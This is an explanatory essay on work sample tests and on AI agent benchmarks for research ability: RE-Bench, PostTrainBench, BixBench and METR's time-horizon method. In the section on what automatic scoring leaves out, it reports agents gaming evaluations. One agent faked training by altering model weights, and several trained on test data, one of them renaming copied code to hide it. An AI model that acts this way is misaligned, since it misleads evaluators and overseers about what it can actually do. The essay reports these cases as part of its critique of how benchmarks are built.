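# What an eight-hour task reveals about research ability in humans and AI agents

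## Work samples, benchmarks and what they are meant to show

In a work sample test, a candidate performs part of a job under standard conditions so that an employer can judge the candidate on the work itself. Employers have given such tests to mechanics, police recruits and sewing machine operators for decades, and psychologists have checked whether people who score well go on to do the job well. AI developers now do something similar when they give an AI system a task that would take a skilled person several hours, often a full working day, and score the result. When the task comes from research, people tend to read a good score as evidence of research ability. Whether they are right depends on how testing works in general and on what a day-long task contains.

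### Signs and samples

In an example from *Work Samples and Simulations*, by the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), applicants for an administrative assistant job transcribe an internal memo or file a stack of paperwork at a workstation much like the one they would use in the job. Trained assessors watch them or count the errors in the memo. OPM recommends the method only where applicants should already have the skills on their first day.

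MATS, a fellowship programme in AI safety research, gives applicants to its empirical track one or two standardized assessments of technical implementation and research taste, meaning skill in judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. A similar test in engineering is better documented. Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the take-home test that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives to applicants for jobs making its AI software run faster on specialised chips. Applicants get a simulated chip and a slow program for it, and have four hours (later two) to reduce the number of clock cycles the program needs. About 1,000 people took the test in its first year and a half.

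The usual argument for testing people this way goes back to the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell, who wrote in 1968 that employers were treating tests as signs when they should have been looking for samples. A sign, such as a high score in verbal reasoning, indicates an underlying disposition from which the employer guesses at behaviour in the job. A sample is a piece of that behaviour. Wernimont and Campbell advised employers to look for samples in an applicant's past work and, if there were none, to set a work sample or simulation. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) had already credited the distinction between signs and samples to Goodenough. Smith's review of the field, *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (1991), describes the benefit of samples as a smaller "inferential leap" between the test and the job.

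The distinction between samples and signs is blurry. Smith lists several reasons why work samples might predict well that have little to do with their resemblance to the job. They may pick out people with more experience, who do not necessarily have more aptitude. They may also motivate the applicants who most want that kind of work. To the extent that either is true, a work sample is also a sign. For example, an employer who watches an applicant do an hour of repair work may be learning indirectly about the applicant's ten years of experience.

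A test's resemblance to a job does not guarantee that its scores will predict performance. Smith describes a 1971 study by Inskeep of three tests for sewing machine operators. Applicants clipped pairs of cloth rectangles together, threaded ten needles, and sewed a set pattern on a slowed-down production machine. All three tasks closely resembled shirt-making, but none of the scores had any measurable relation to what the operators earned at piece rates. Smith suspects the problem was the earnings figures, which may have been a poor measure of how well people sewed.

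### Criterion, validity and reliability

In that study, earnings were the criterion, the outcome that a test is supposed to predict. Supervisors' ratings, sales, output and training grades also serve as criteria, and all have faults. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, warns that supervisors' ratings vary with how much they like a subordinate and whether the two share an ethnicity. The US armed services long relied on training grades, which were credible and easy to get but came mostly from written tests of knowledge, according to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991). A good criterion is even harder to find for research, because the value of a finding can take years to become clear, and people disagree about it even then.

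Hiring studies usually report a test's validity as the correlation between applicants' scores and the criterion. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, ranking applicants by score would also rank them perfectly on the criterion. At 0, a straight-line prediction based on the score would not help an employer predict the criterion. Work samples do comparatively well by this measure.

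Validity can also mean, more broadly, how far the evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) stresses that validity in this sense is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, never of the test alone. A typing test can support the conclusion that someone types well without giving any support to the conclusion that they would manage an office well.

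Reliability is a different matter. It is how far a score would repeat with other tasks, on other occasions or with other graders. Classical test theory writes an observed score X as a true score T plus an error E, and defines reliability as the share of the spread in scores that comes from true differences between people:

X = T + E,  reliability = variance of T / variance of X

With a reliability of 0.8, four fifths of the variance in applicants' scores reflects real differences between them and the rest is noise. No test has a reliability of 1, partly because no examinee is completely consistent, as the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* notes. A test can be reliable without being valid for its purpose. Even if each of Inskeep's operators had taken the same time to thread ten needles every week, those times would still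 have failed to predict their earnings.

Smith reports a related warning from the reviewers Robertson and Kandola. Some studies had used a short work sample to predict performance on a longer one, and reported impressive correlations. But a correlation between two such similar tests is closer to a measure of reliability, and doesn't show that either test predicts performance on the job. The same objection applies to defending an AI benchmark on the grounds that it agrees with another.

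### Agents, benchmarks and verifiable tasks

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act over many steps. For example, it might open a file, change some code, run the program, read the error message and try again. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. A score always reflects the model and scaffold together.

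A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the classic kind as a problem, a shared dataset, a measure of success and a public ranking. Its example is MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits that a model has to identify. Current methods get about 99.87% of them right, so the benchmark is saturated, meaning it can barely distinguish between good systems. Agent benchmarks test a course of action instead of a single answer. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), which sorts papers on benchmarks, counts a benchmark as testing agents only if they act over multiple steps in an environment. *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that check a final answer, an artifact such as a document or program, the state in which the agent left its environment, or a whole workflow.

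Many of these tasks are verifiable, meaning that a program can score the result against a fixed measure. In Anthropic's take-home test, for example, the simulator counts clock cycles. This makes scoring easy and consistent, but it also restricts the test to problems for which someone could define success in advance. Hume says that the engineers' work now consists more of hard debugging, systems design and finding ways to verify that a system is correct, and that these are difficult to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

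### The parts of research

A research project involves at least seven kinds of work. A typical eight-hour verifiable task includes some of them in full, reduces others and omits the rest. The last column of the table roughly matches each kind to the taxonomy in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is a US database of occupations and their tasks. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the names of the taxonomy's six categories.

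| Part of research | In a typical eight-hour task? | Nearest Epoch AI category |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | No, the task supplies it | Decide |
| Forming hypotheses | In part: guesses about what will raise the score | Design |
| Designing experiments | In part: the measure of success is already fixed | Design |
| Building and running them | Yes, and it takes most of the time | Build, Run |
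| Interpreting results | In part: the score shows whether a change helped, and nobody has to explain why | Analyze |
| Deciding to continue or stop | Barely: the agent can drop an approach but not the project | Decide |
| Writing up | Seldom, and seldom for credit | Communicate |

The comparison also shows that the seven parts omit some work. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks, including monitoring training runs and keeping large computing clusters running, which matter a great deal in an AI company but are rarely part of how people picture a scientist's work. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, adds studying other people's work.

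In those interviews, researchers told Epoch AI that coming up with hypotheses is fast and implementing them is slow, and that both are crucial. Six of the eight predicted that AI able to solve the evaluation tasks under discussion would automate a substantial fraction of their working hours. But the time an activity takes can be a poor guide to its importance. A ten-minute decision may determine whether the next three months of work are worthwhile, and a day-long task can reproduce most of what a researcher does in a day without testing that decision.

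### From a score to a claim

Suppose an agent halves the running time of a program in an eight-hour task, and someone concludes that it can do research. The philosopher of testing Michael Kane treats a conclusion like this as the end of a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka carry the idea over to AI benchmarks and write it as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, A stands for additional assumptions, and I is the inference. The measurement yields little without the assumptions. For a claim about research ability they come in four steps.

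**A score may not fairly reflect the performance.** In one benchmark, an agent plays an airline's service desk, and the designers expected it to refuse to change a basic economy booking. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the rules allowed a cabin upgrade, after which they also allowed the flight change. The benchmark counted this as a failure, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. Scores can also be too high. Peh and colleagues point out that when an applicant pastes the whole task into an AI assistant and submits the reply, the score measures the assistant. Hume estimates that by May 2025, more than half of Anthropic's applicants would have done better by delegating the test entirely to Claude.

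**The performance would repeat on similar tasks.** People's results vary a good deal with the tasks they get. With AI, the model's training data may also have included the problem. Hume built a new test around a tricky way of rearranging data on a chip, and Opus 4.5 solved it. Hume attributed this to plentiful training data, since engineers on many platforms had struggled with the same problem. The model failed when Hume tried it on a puzzle in a deliberately strange, tiny programming language.

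Using a benchmark to judge research ability assumes that performance on it carries over to the job. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small language model with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. It argues that the benchmarks behind METR's "time horizon", a widely quoted measure of the length of task that agents can complete, miss much of the second kind of work.

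Using a work sample as evidence of an ability assumes that the job requires that ability. Even a perfect forecast of how well someone would speed up programs at Anthropic wouldn't show whether that person could find a research question worth asking, because the job may seldom call for it. Psychologists use the term "construct under-representation" when a test leaves out part of what it claims to measure, a problem that careful scoring can't fix.

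Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison of an inference to a bridge, in which each step is a span and one failing span can bring down the whole even if the others hold. Evidence for one step therefore cannot make up for missing evidence at another. Running an agent a hundred more times on similar tasks is fairly easy, but it strengthens only the second step.

### Ranks and levels

Hiring tests and agent benchmarks also differ in purpose. An employer with forty applicants and two posts needs to rank the applicants, so Hume designed the take-home test to produce a wide spread of scores and to have more depth than even strong applicants could exhaust. People who read agent benchmarks often want to know an absolute level of ability instead. The first question in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* is "Can AI do my job?" A ranking of models cannot answer it, because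 even the best model may be unable to do the job.

Absolute scores are also less reliable than rankings. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph, they followed the original method as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet provides much stronger evidence about which models are better than about how good any of them is.

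Anthropic's exam has served both purposes. In November 2025 the company announced that Opus 4.5 had scored higher than any human candidate had within the two-hour limit. The score came from a method that pools several attempts and selects among them. The company acknowledged in the same announcement that the exam does not test collaboration, communication or the instincts that people develop over years.

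That omission had done little visible harm with human applicants. Hume reports that several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study, with little on paper except a strong test result. They evidently had whatever else the job required, or soon acquired it. People who have the skills a test measures often also have skills it leaves out. An employer cannot assume this of a language model, which may have only the measured skills, and good experience with human hires is not evidence either way.

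## How eight-hour research tasks are built and scored

*RE-Bench* (2024) is a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous capabilities. METR gave the tasks to both human experts and agents to compare their scores. The tasks are also part of a larger METR suite. *Evaluating frontier AI R&D capabilities of language model agents against human experts*, an unsigned summary of the project, reports that 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. About 82% of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution.

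### One task, step by step

In the task called Optimize LLM Foundry, a person or agent must make a script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. The script fine-tunes a language model, which means training an already trained model further on new examples. The person or agent starts with the working script, a machine with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of training) and a time limit. They can edit, run and time the script repeatedly until time runs out. A program then measures how long the submitted script takes to fine-tune the model on 1,000 examples. The original takes 272 seconds and METR's reference solution takes 94.

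The raw score is the natural logarithm of the running time, so 272 seconds becomes 5.61 and 94 seconds becomes 4.54. On a log scale every halving of the time counts equally, whether it is from 272 seconds to 136 or from 136 to 68. To compare tasks with different units, evaluators rescale the scores so that the starting code gets 0 and the reference solution gets 1:

scaled score = (score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

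For example, an engineer who cuts the script's runtime to 160 seconds has a raw score of 5.08 and a scaled score of about 0.5.

A scaled score can exceed 1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card (2026) reports that the model cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47. Google DeepMind calls this double the human baseline, which is true of the speed, since the baseline is 94 seconds, but the score on the log scale is about 1.6.

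The other six tasks work in the same way, with different measures:

| Task | What the program measures | Starting point | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Running time of a fine-tuning script | 272 s | 94 s |
| Optimize a kernel | Running time of a small GPU program | 4.76 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Fix embedding | Prediction error of a damaged language model after repair | 10.5 | 2.8 |
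| Restricted architecture | Prediction error of a text model built without division or exponentiation | 7.64 | 4.6 |
| Scaling law | Quality of a forecast of the best settings for a large training run, based on small ones | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | How often a small chatbot's answers win, with another model as judge | 54% | 85% |
| Rust contests | Share of programming problems that an old model, GPT-3.5, solves with the scaffold provided | 0% | 13% |

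METR deliberately chose problems like these. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, a talk about models from late 2024, Beth Barnes of METR describes them as optimisation or prediction problems in which "you're trying to make a number go up". Some have a twist, such as the ban on division and exponentiation, so that nobody can do well just by following a standard tutorial.

### Eight hours in one run or sixteen

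In the same talk, Barnes showed two graphs of agents and people on these tasks, one meant to calm the audience and the other to scare it. The calming graph compared some of the better human experts with an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which spent its eight hours on a single run. The people started slowly but ended up with much higher scores and were still improving, while the model levelled off. The model scored much higher in the scary graph, for which METR used a newer version and, more importantly, split its eight hours into separate 30-minute attempts and kept only the best.

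Evaluators call this best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts. Suppose, to take an invented example, that an agent succeeds in one run out of five. The chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the chance that at least one run succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁸ ≈ 0.83

With sixteen runs the chance is 0.97. A reader who sees only "83%" could easily take an unreliable agent for a fairly reliable one.

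This calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of success, but on real tasks the chance varies from task to task. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest, its average is still 0.2, but the best of eight runs succeeds on only 49% of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent based on GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of them, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where extra attempts would help.

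Best-of-k also requires a way to tell which attempt was best. If an agent had to pick one of its eight runs at random, its chance would fall back to 20%. RE-Bench agents can usually see their own scores as they work, but not in the scaling-law task. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) therefore uses the average of all runs for that task and the best run for the others.

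Barnes wondered whether best-of-k was a fair comparison or cheating, since most real tasks have no clear measure of success and nobody can restart them at will. A failed attempt in a sandbox does no harm, but an agent that makes a mistake while running part of a research organisation may damage other people's work. Barnes thought this mattered less for AI research, because people could build enough structure around unreliable models to get a lot of useful work from them.

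The distinction between one long run and many short ones also depends partly on the scaffold. METR researchers point out in joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* (2026) that a scaffold could make several independent attempts in sequence and submit the highest-scoring one, which would look like a single run from the outside. They had expected RE-Bench scores to level off as the number of attempts grew, and were surprised when the scores kept rising.

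Human time budgets vary too. On PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which agents replicate machine-learning papers, people who had or were studying for PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent. joelbkr notes that these people had four times as long as the agent and that their score was the best of three attempts.

### How agents' results have moved

Stanford AIMS Lab's database page *RE-Bench* lists the share of runs each model passed, based on METR's published logs. GPT-4o passed none, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 9%. OpenAI's o3 passed 19%, and GPT-5 passed 38%. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, passed 62%. Opus 4.6, which METR added to its results in February 2026, passed 97%.

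These percentages are the share of runs that cleared a cut-off, not scaled scores. METR records each run as a 1 if its score clears the cut-off and a 0 if it doesn't, so a run that barely clears it counts as much as one that far exceeds it. The database doesn't give the cut-off, so we know that Opus 4.6 cleared it in 97% of runs, but not whether it was set at the reference solution, a typical expert's result or something easier. The 97% is also probably based on only about forty runs, because there are seven tasks and METR normally runs each one six times. Still, a benchmark on which a model passes 97% of runs is close to saturated at that cut-off.

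Google DeepMind's figures for RE-Bench seem to conflict with these. In the Stanford database, Gemini 3 Pro passes only 35% of runs, but Google DeepMind reports an average scaled score of 1.04 for it, slightly better than the reference solutions. It reports an average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Much of the gap probably comes from the method. Google DeepMind reports that the agent has 32 hours for each task, split into 16 two-hour attempts. The evaluators make 24 runs, repeatedly draw samples of 16 from them and take the best score in each sample. They leave out the two tasks that need internet access. They also average scores that have no upper limit, so a very fast fine-tuning script can make up for a poor result elsewhere. A model can therefore fail most of its runs and still beat the reference solutions on average.

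Google DeepMind nevertheless placed both models below the level at which it would raise an alert about AI automating its research. It justifies using RE-Bench by arguing that the tasks cover only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. A high score would not show that a model is likely to speed up progress.

### A hiring test that models came to pass

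Anthropic had to change its take-home test for engineers as its models improved. The test asks applicants to reduce the number of clock cycles that a program needs, and Claude Opus 4 did better than almost all applicants did in the original four hours. Hume used that model to find where it began to struggle, and started the second version of the test from that point. According to Mintlify, which hosts notes on the published test, the starting program needed 147,734 cycles in the original version and 18,532 in the revised one. Hume also cut the time limit to two hours, because four-hour slots were hard to schedule and delayed hiring by weeks.

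Opus 4.5 met the passing threshold of the second version in under an hour. It then stopped because it concluded that the chip's memory speed ruled out further gains. Most people who take the test reach the same conclusion. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found a trick that got around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best result any applicant achieved in that time. That applicant had relied heavily on Claude 4.

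Hume's hint is important for anyone who wants to read the result as evidence of research ability. Knowing that a better solution exists tells you to keep looking, and researchers working on an open problem usually don't know that. However, the model also did well in more rigorous trials with Anthropic's test-time compute harness, a set-up that spends additional computation on a problem. Hume gives these cycle counts, where lower is better:

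| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Opus 4, many hours in the harness | 2,164 |
| Opus 4.5, casual session (about equal to the best human in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Opus 4.5, two hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

As of January 2026, the fastest human solution with unlimited time was still substantially better than any of these. On the same test, Opus 4.5 was therefore ahead of people at two hours but behind the best of them when they had no time limit. One reason is that people typically spend half of a two-hour test understanding the problem before they start optimising. A short test measures how quickly someone can understand an unfamiliar problem as well as how good they are at solving it.

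Hume considered asking applicants to beat what Claude could do alone, but thought they would spend the two hours trying to keep up with it. The current test consists of unusual programming puzzles that Opus 4.5 failed. It includes no debugging tools, so that applicants have to judge how much time to spend building their own. Hume reports that early scores correlate well with the quality of applicants' past work, but regrets that the puzzles are less like the job than the original test was.

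### PostTrainBench

RE-Bench agents start with a narrow problem and, in many of the tasks, code that already runs. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a broader job: post-training, which turns a raw language model that can only continue a text into a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours, internet access and one powerful GPU (an H100) to improve a small raw model's score on one benchmark. It had to find training data and write the training program itself. A program then tested the model on questions that the agent was not allowed to train on. The study paired each of four raw models with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

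One run shows how much the time limit can matter. Opus 4.5 was training Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, to write short Python functions, and began with about 203,000 examples. The training timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. At that pace, it would have taken almost 15 hours. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a first version, then trained again on 30,000. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and raised the model's score from 0% to 37%.

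Across all combinations, the raw models scored a weighted average of 7.5%. Sonnet 4.5 raised this to 9.9%, Opus 4.5 to 17.1% and Opus 4.6, the best agent, to 23.2%. The official assistants that companies built from the same raw models scored 51.1%. Raw models often lose points by answering in the wrong format, so the agents' gains are less impressive than they look. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, the raw models scored 18.1%.

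Unlike RE-Bench, PostTrainBench has no results from a human expert given the same ten hours as the agents. The official assistants are a poor substitute because teams of specialists built them to be good at many things, typically with thousands of hours of GPU time, whereas an agent only had to raise one score. These differences explain how agents could do much worse than the official assistants on average and still beat them on some tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, trained Gemma-3-4B to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

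Many agents left much of their time unused. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped well before ten hours.

The scaffold also made a large difference. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% with an open-source one. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by adding structure to the agent's work. One organises different ways of preparing the training data into a tree that the agent can search.

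### What an automatic score leaves out

Automatic scoring requires defining success in advance, which is easy when the goal is speed but harder when the task is closer to ordinary science. For *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) built 20 tasks from published studies in computational biology. Agents received the raw data and had to reproduce 138 of the studies' results, such as tables of gene activity, which a program compared with the published versions. Koch and colleagues had to specify the methods in the instructions, because an agent that chose a different but equally valid method could have failed when its output looked different. They acknowledge that the benchmark therefore does not test whether agents can decide which questions or analyses are worth pursuing.

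Koch and colleagues explain their pass mark, which the Stanford page does not do. Experts helped them set it at the similarity score above which a result kept its main biological meaning. The best model, GPT 5.6 Sol, passed on 48% of the results. Claude Opus 5 did well on most tasks but fell to 41% overall because the automatic grading penalized it for putting some results in the wrong format.

Scoring programs can also credit an agent for work it hasn't done. In one METR task, Barnes recalled, an agent skipped the training it was supposed to do and slightly altered the numbers inside the model to imitate the effect. The result performed as well as the reference model. On PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues used another language model to look for cheating and gave cheating agents the raw model's score. They found 23 cases of agents training on test material, 12 of them in 84 runs by Opus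 4.6, the best performer. In one case, Opus 4.6 had renamed copied functions, which made the copying harder to spot.

Another possible drawback is that AI companies can train models on any task that a program can score. A commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* guessed in 2025 that agents would therefore improve faster on such tasks than on realistic work. Barnes predicted that training would raise the results of single runs to the level of best-of-k wherever success is easy to measure. If they are right, scores on these benchmarks will increasingly overstate what agents can do on other work.

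Designers accept these drawbacks of automatic grading mainly because grading by judges is slow and inconsistent. Koch and colleagues chose automatic grading to avoid the ambiguity of judges applying written criteria. Automatic grading also applies the same standard to people and agents, and it can score every attempt in a best-of-k comparison. A full METR evaluation of one model involves about 1,000 runs. Human reviewers look at the runs that software or a colleague has flagged as suspicious, and the process still takes at least one to two weeks.

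## How task length is turned into a time horizon

METR reduces the results of those 1,000 or so runs to one number for each model, its time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR measures a task's length by its human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to do it.

A time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks METR includes, how long people took to do them, and what shape of curve METR assumes. People have compared METR's graph of time horizons with Moore's law and with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that, unlike time horizons, those two graphs track physical quantities.

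### Timing people

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a set of 228 tasks in January 2026. Of these, 66 are single steps of computer work, some of which take a person about a second. Another 157 are software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems from METR's HCAST set, and five come from RE-Bench. No task takes more than 30 hours.

Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long debugging job is a single task, because each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already failed.

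To measure how long a task takes humans, METR pays contractors to attempt it, typically collecting about four attempts per task. The contractors are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. In METR's original study, according to the blog post *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people earned extra for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached eight hours without finishing.

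METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5 hours. The geometric mean suits times that differ by multiples, and one very slow person affects it less than the ordinary average.

Leaving out failed attempts makes some tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three skilled people run out of time after eight hours and a fourth finishes in five. The task counts as a five-hour task, although most of them couldn't do it in eight. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that including failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

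METR has no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. Valid timings are scarcest for long tasks. METR timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Individual attempts and expert estimates are both rough measures of a task's length. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a research note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated that about 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of four. If an expert estimates that a task takes 12 hours, its true length could easily be anywhere from 3 to 48 hours.

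Most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a particular body of code. METR's contractors start without any of these, because its tasks are self-contained to be fair to people and agents alike. A bug that takes a program's maintainer twenty minutes might take a good engineer who has never seen the program half a day. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an established member of staff does in a day.

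### From passes and failures to a curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a pass or a failure for each of an agent's runs. Repeated runs on one task tend to come out the same way, so they add less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p / (1 − p). The values of a and b differ between models. Each time a task's length doubles, log₂(t) goes up by 1 and the log-odds go down by b, so a large b means that the chance of success drops steeply as tasks get longer.

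When the chance of success is 50%, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. The right-hand side must then also be 0, which happens when log₂(t) = a/b. The 50% time horizon is therefore

t = 2^(a/b)

Take an invented agent with b = 0.6 and, measuring t in hours, a = 1.8. Its 50% horizon is 2^(1.8/0.6) = 2³ = 8 hours. The formula gives these chances of success on tasks of other lengths:

| Human time | Log-odds | Chance of success |
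|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.0 | 95% |
| 1 hour | 1.8 | 86% |
| 2 hours | 1.2 | 77% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 32 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

METR also publishes an 80% horizon. A chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so this agent's 80% horizon is 2^((1.8 − 1.39)/0.6), or about 1.6 hours. That is a fifth of its 8-hour headline figure. A steeper slope narrows the gap. A second agent with the same 8-hour horizon but b = 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of about 3.6 hours.

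Employers would often want more reliability than that, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

METR chooses the values of a and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks from larger families of similar tasks. For example, each task in a family of four counts half as much as a task that is the only one in its family.

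The eight hours in an eight-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two. You also can't infer an agent's time horizon from a company's report that it worked on something for three days.

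### What METR has found

The table gives some of METR's 50% horizons. The first five come from the January 2026 release and the last from March 2026, after METR had corrected an error in its method. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, quotes the interval for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
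| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It draws new sets of task families, tasks and runs at random from the ones it has, fits the curve again each time and looks at how much the horizon varies. An interval shows how different the result might have been with another set of tasks of the same general kind. The intervals don't account for errors in the human times, and ErnestScribbler found that including these errors makes the intervals 14% wider.

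The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has been faster recently, and METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

These rates depend on the choice of tasks. With the 170 tasks that METR used before January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR then removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend from older to newer models became steeper.

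Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every task took twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of handling the human times, and none changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, although some changed the horizons a lot. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which has not been tested, the longest tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

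### Running out of hard tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide because the task suite is close to saturated. Most of the tasks in METR's original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The top of the interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

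When an agent passes most of the long tasks, there are few failures to show where its success rate drops to half, so the fitted curve depends heavily on shorter tasks. As a result, doing better on short tasks can lower an agent's estimated horizon. When Barry took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

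The 50% horizon fell because the fitted curve became steeper once Barry removed agents' occasional failures on very short tasks. METR's formula predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so each failure counts heavily against a steep curve. Including the failures therefore produces a flatter curve, which takes longer to fall to 50%. The 80% horizon rose instead, almost doubling to over two hours.

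In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had a similar effect. Its software had penalized large values of b, which made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

Barry went on to test other choices that METR could reasonably have made. These are the results for Opus 4.6, whose published horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes:

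| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| A different shape of curve | Up to about 35% lower |
| Leaving out the tasks that are public | 40% lower, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower |
| Correcting for random error in human times | About 36% lower, at 7 hours 38 minutes |

To correct for random error in the human times, Barry added more error, measured how far the horizon rose, and used the result to estimate the horizon with no error. The estimate is rough, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. Some reduction is expected because METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest listed times. ErnestScribbler's adjustment for failed human attempts raises the horizon instead, so it isn't clear whether more accurate human times would raise or lower the horizons overall.

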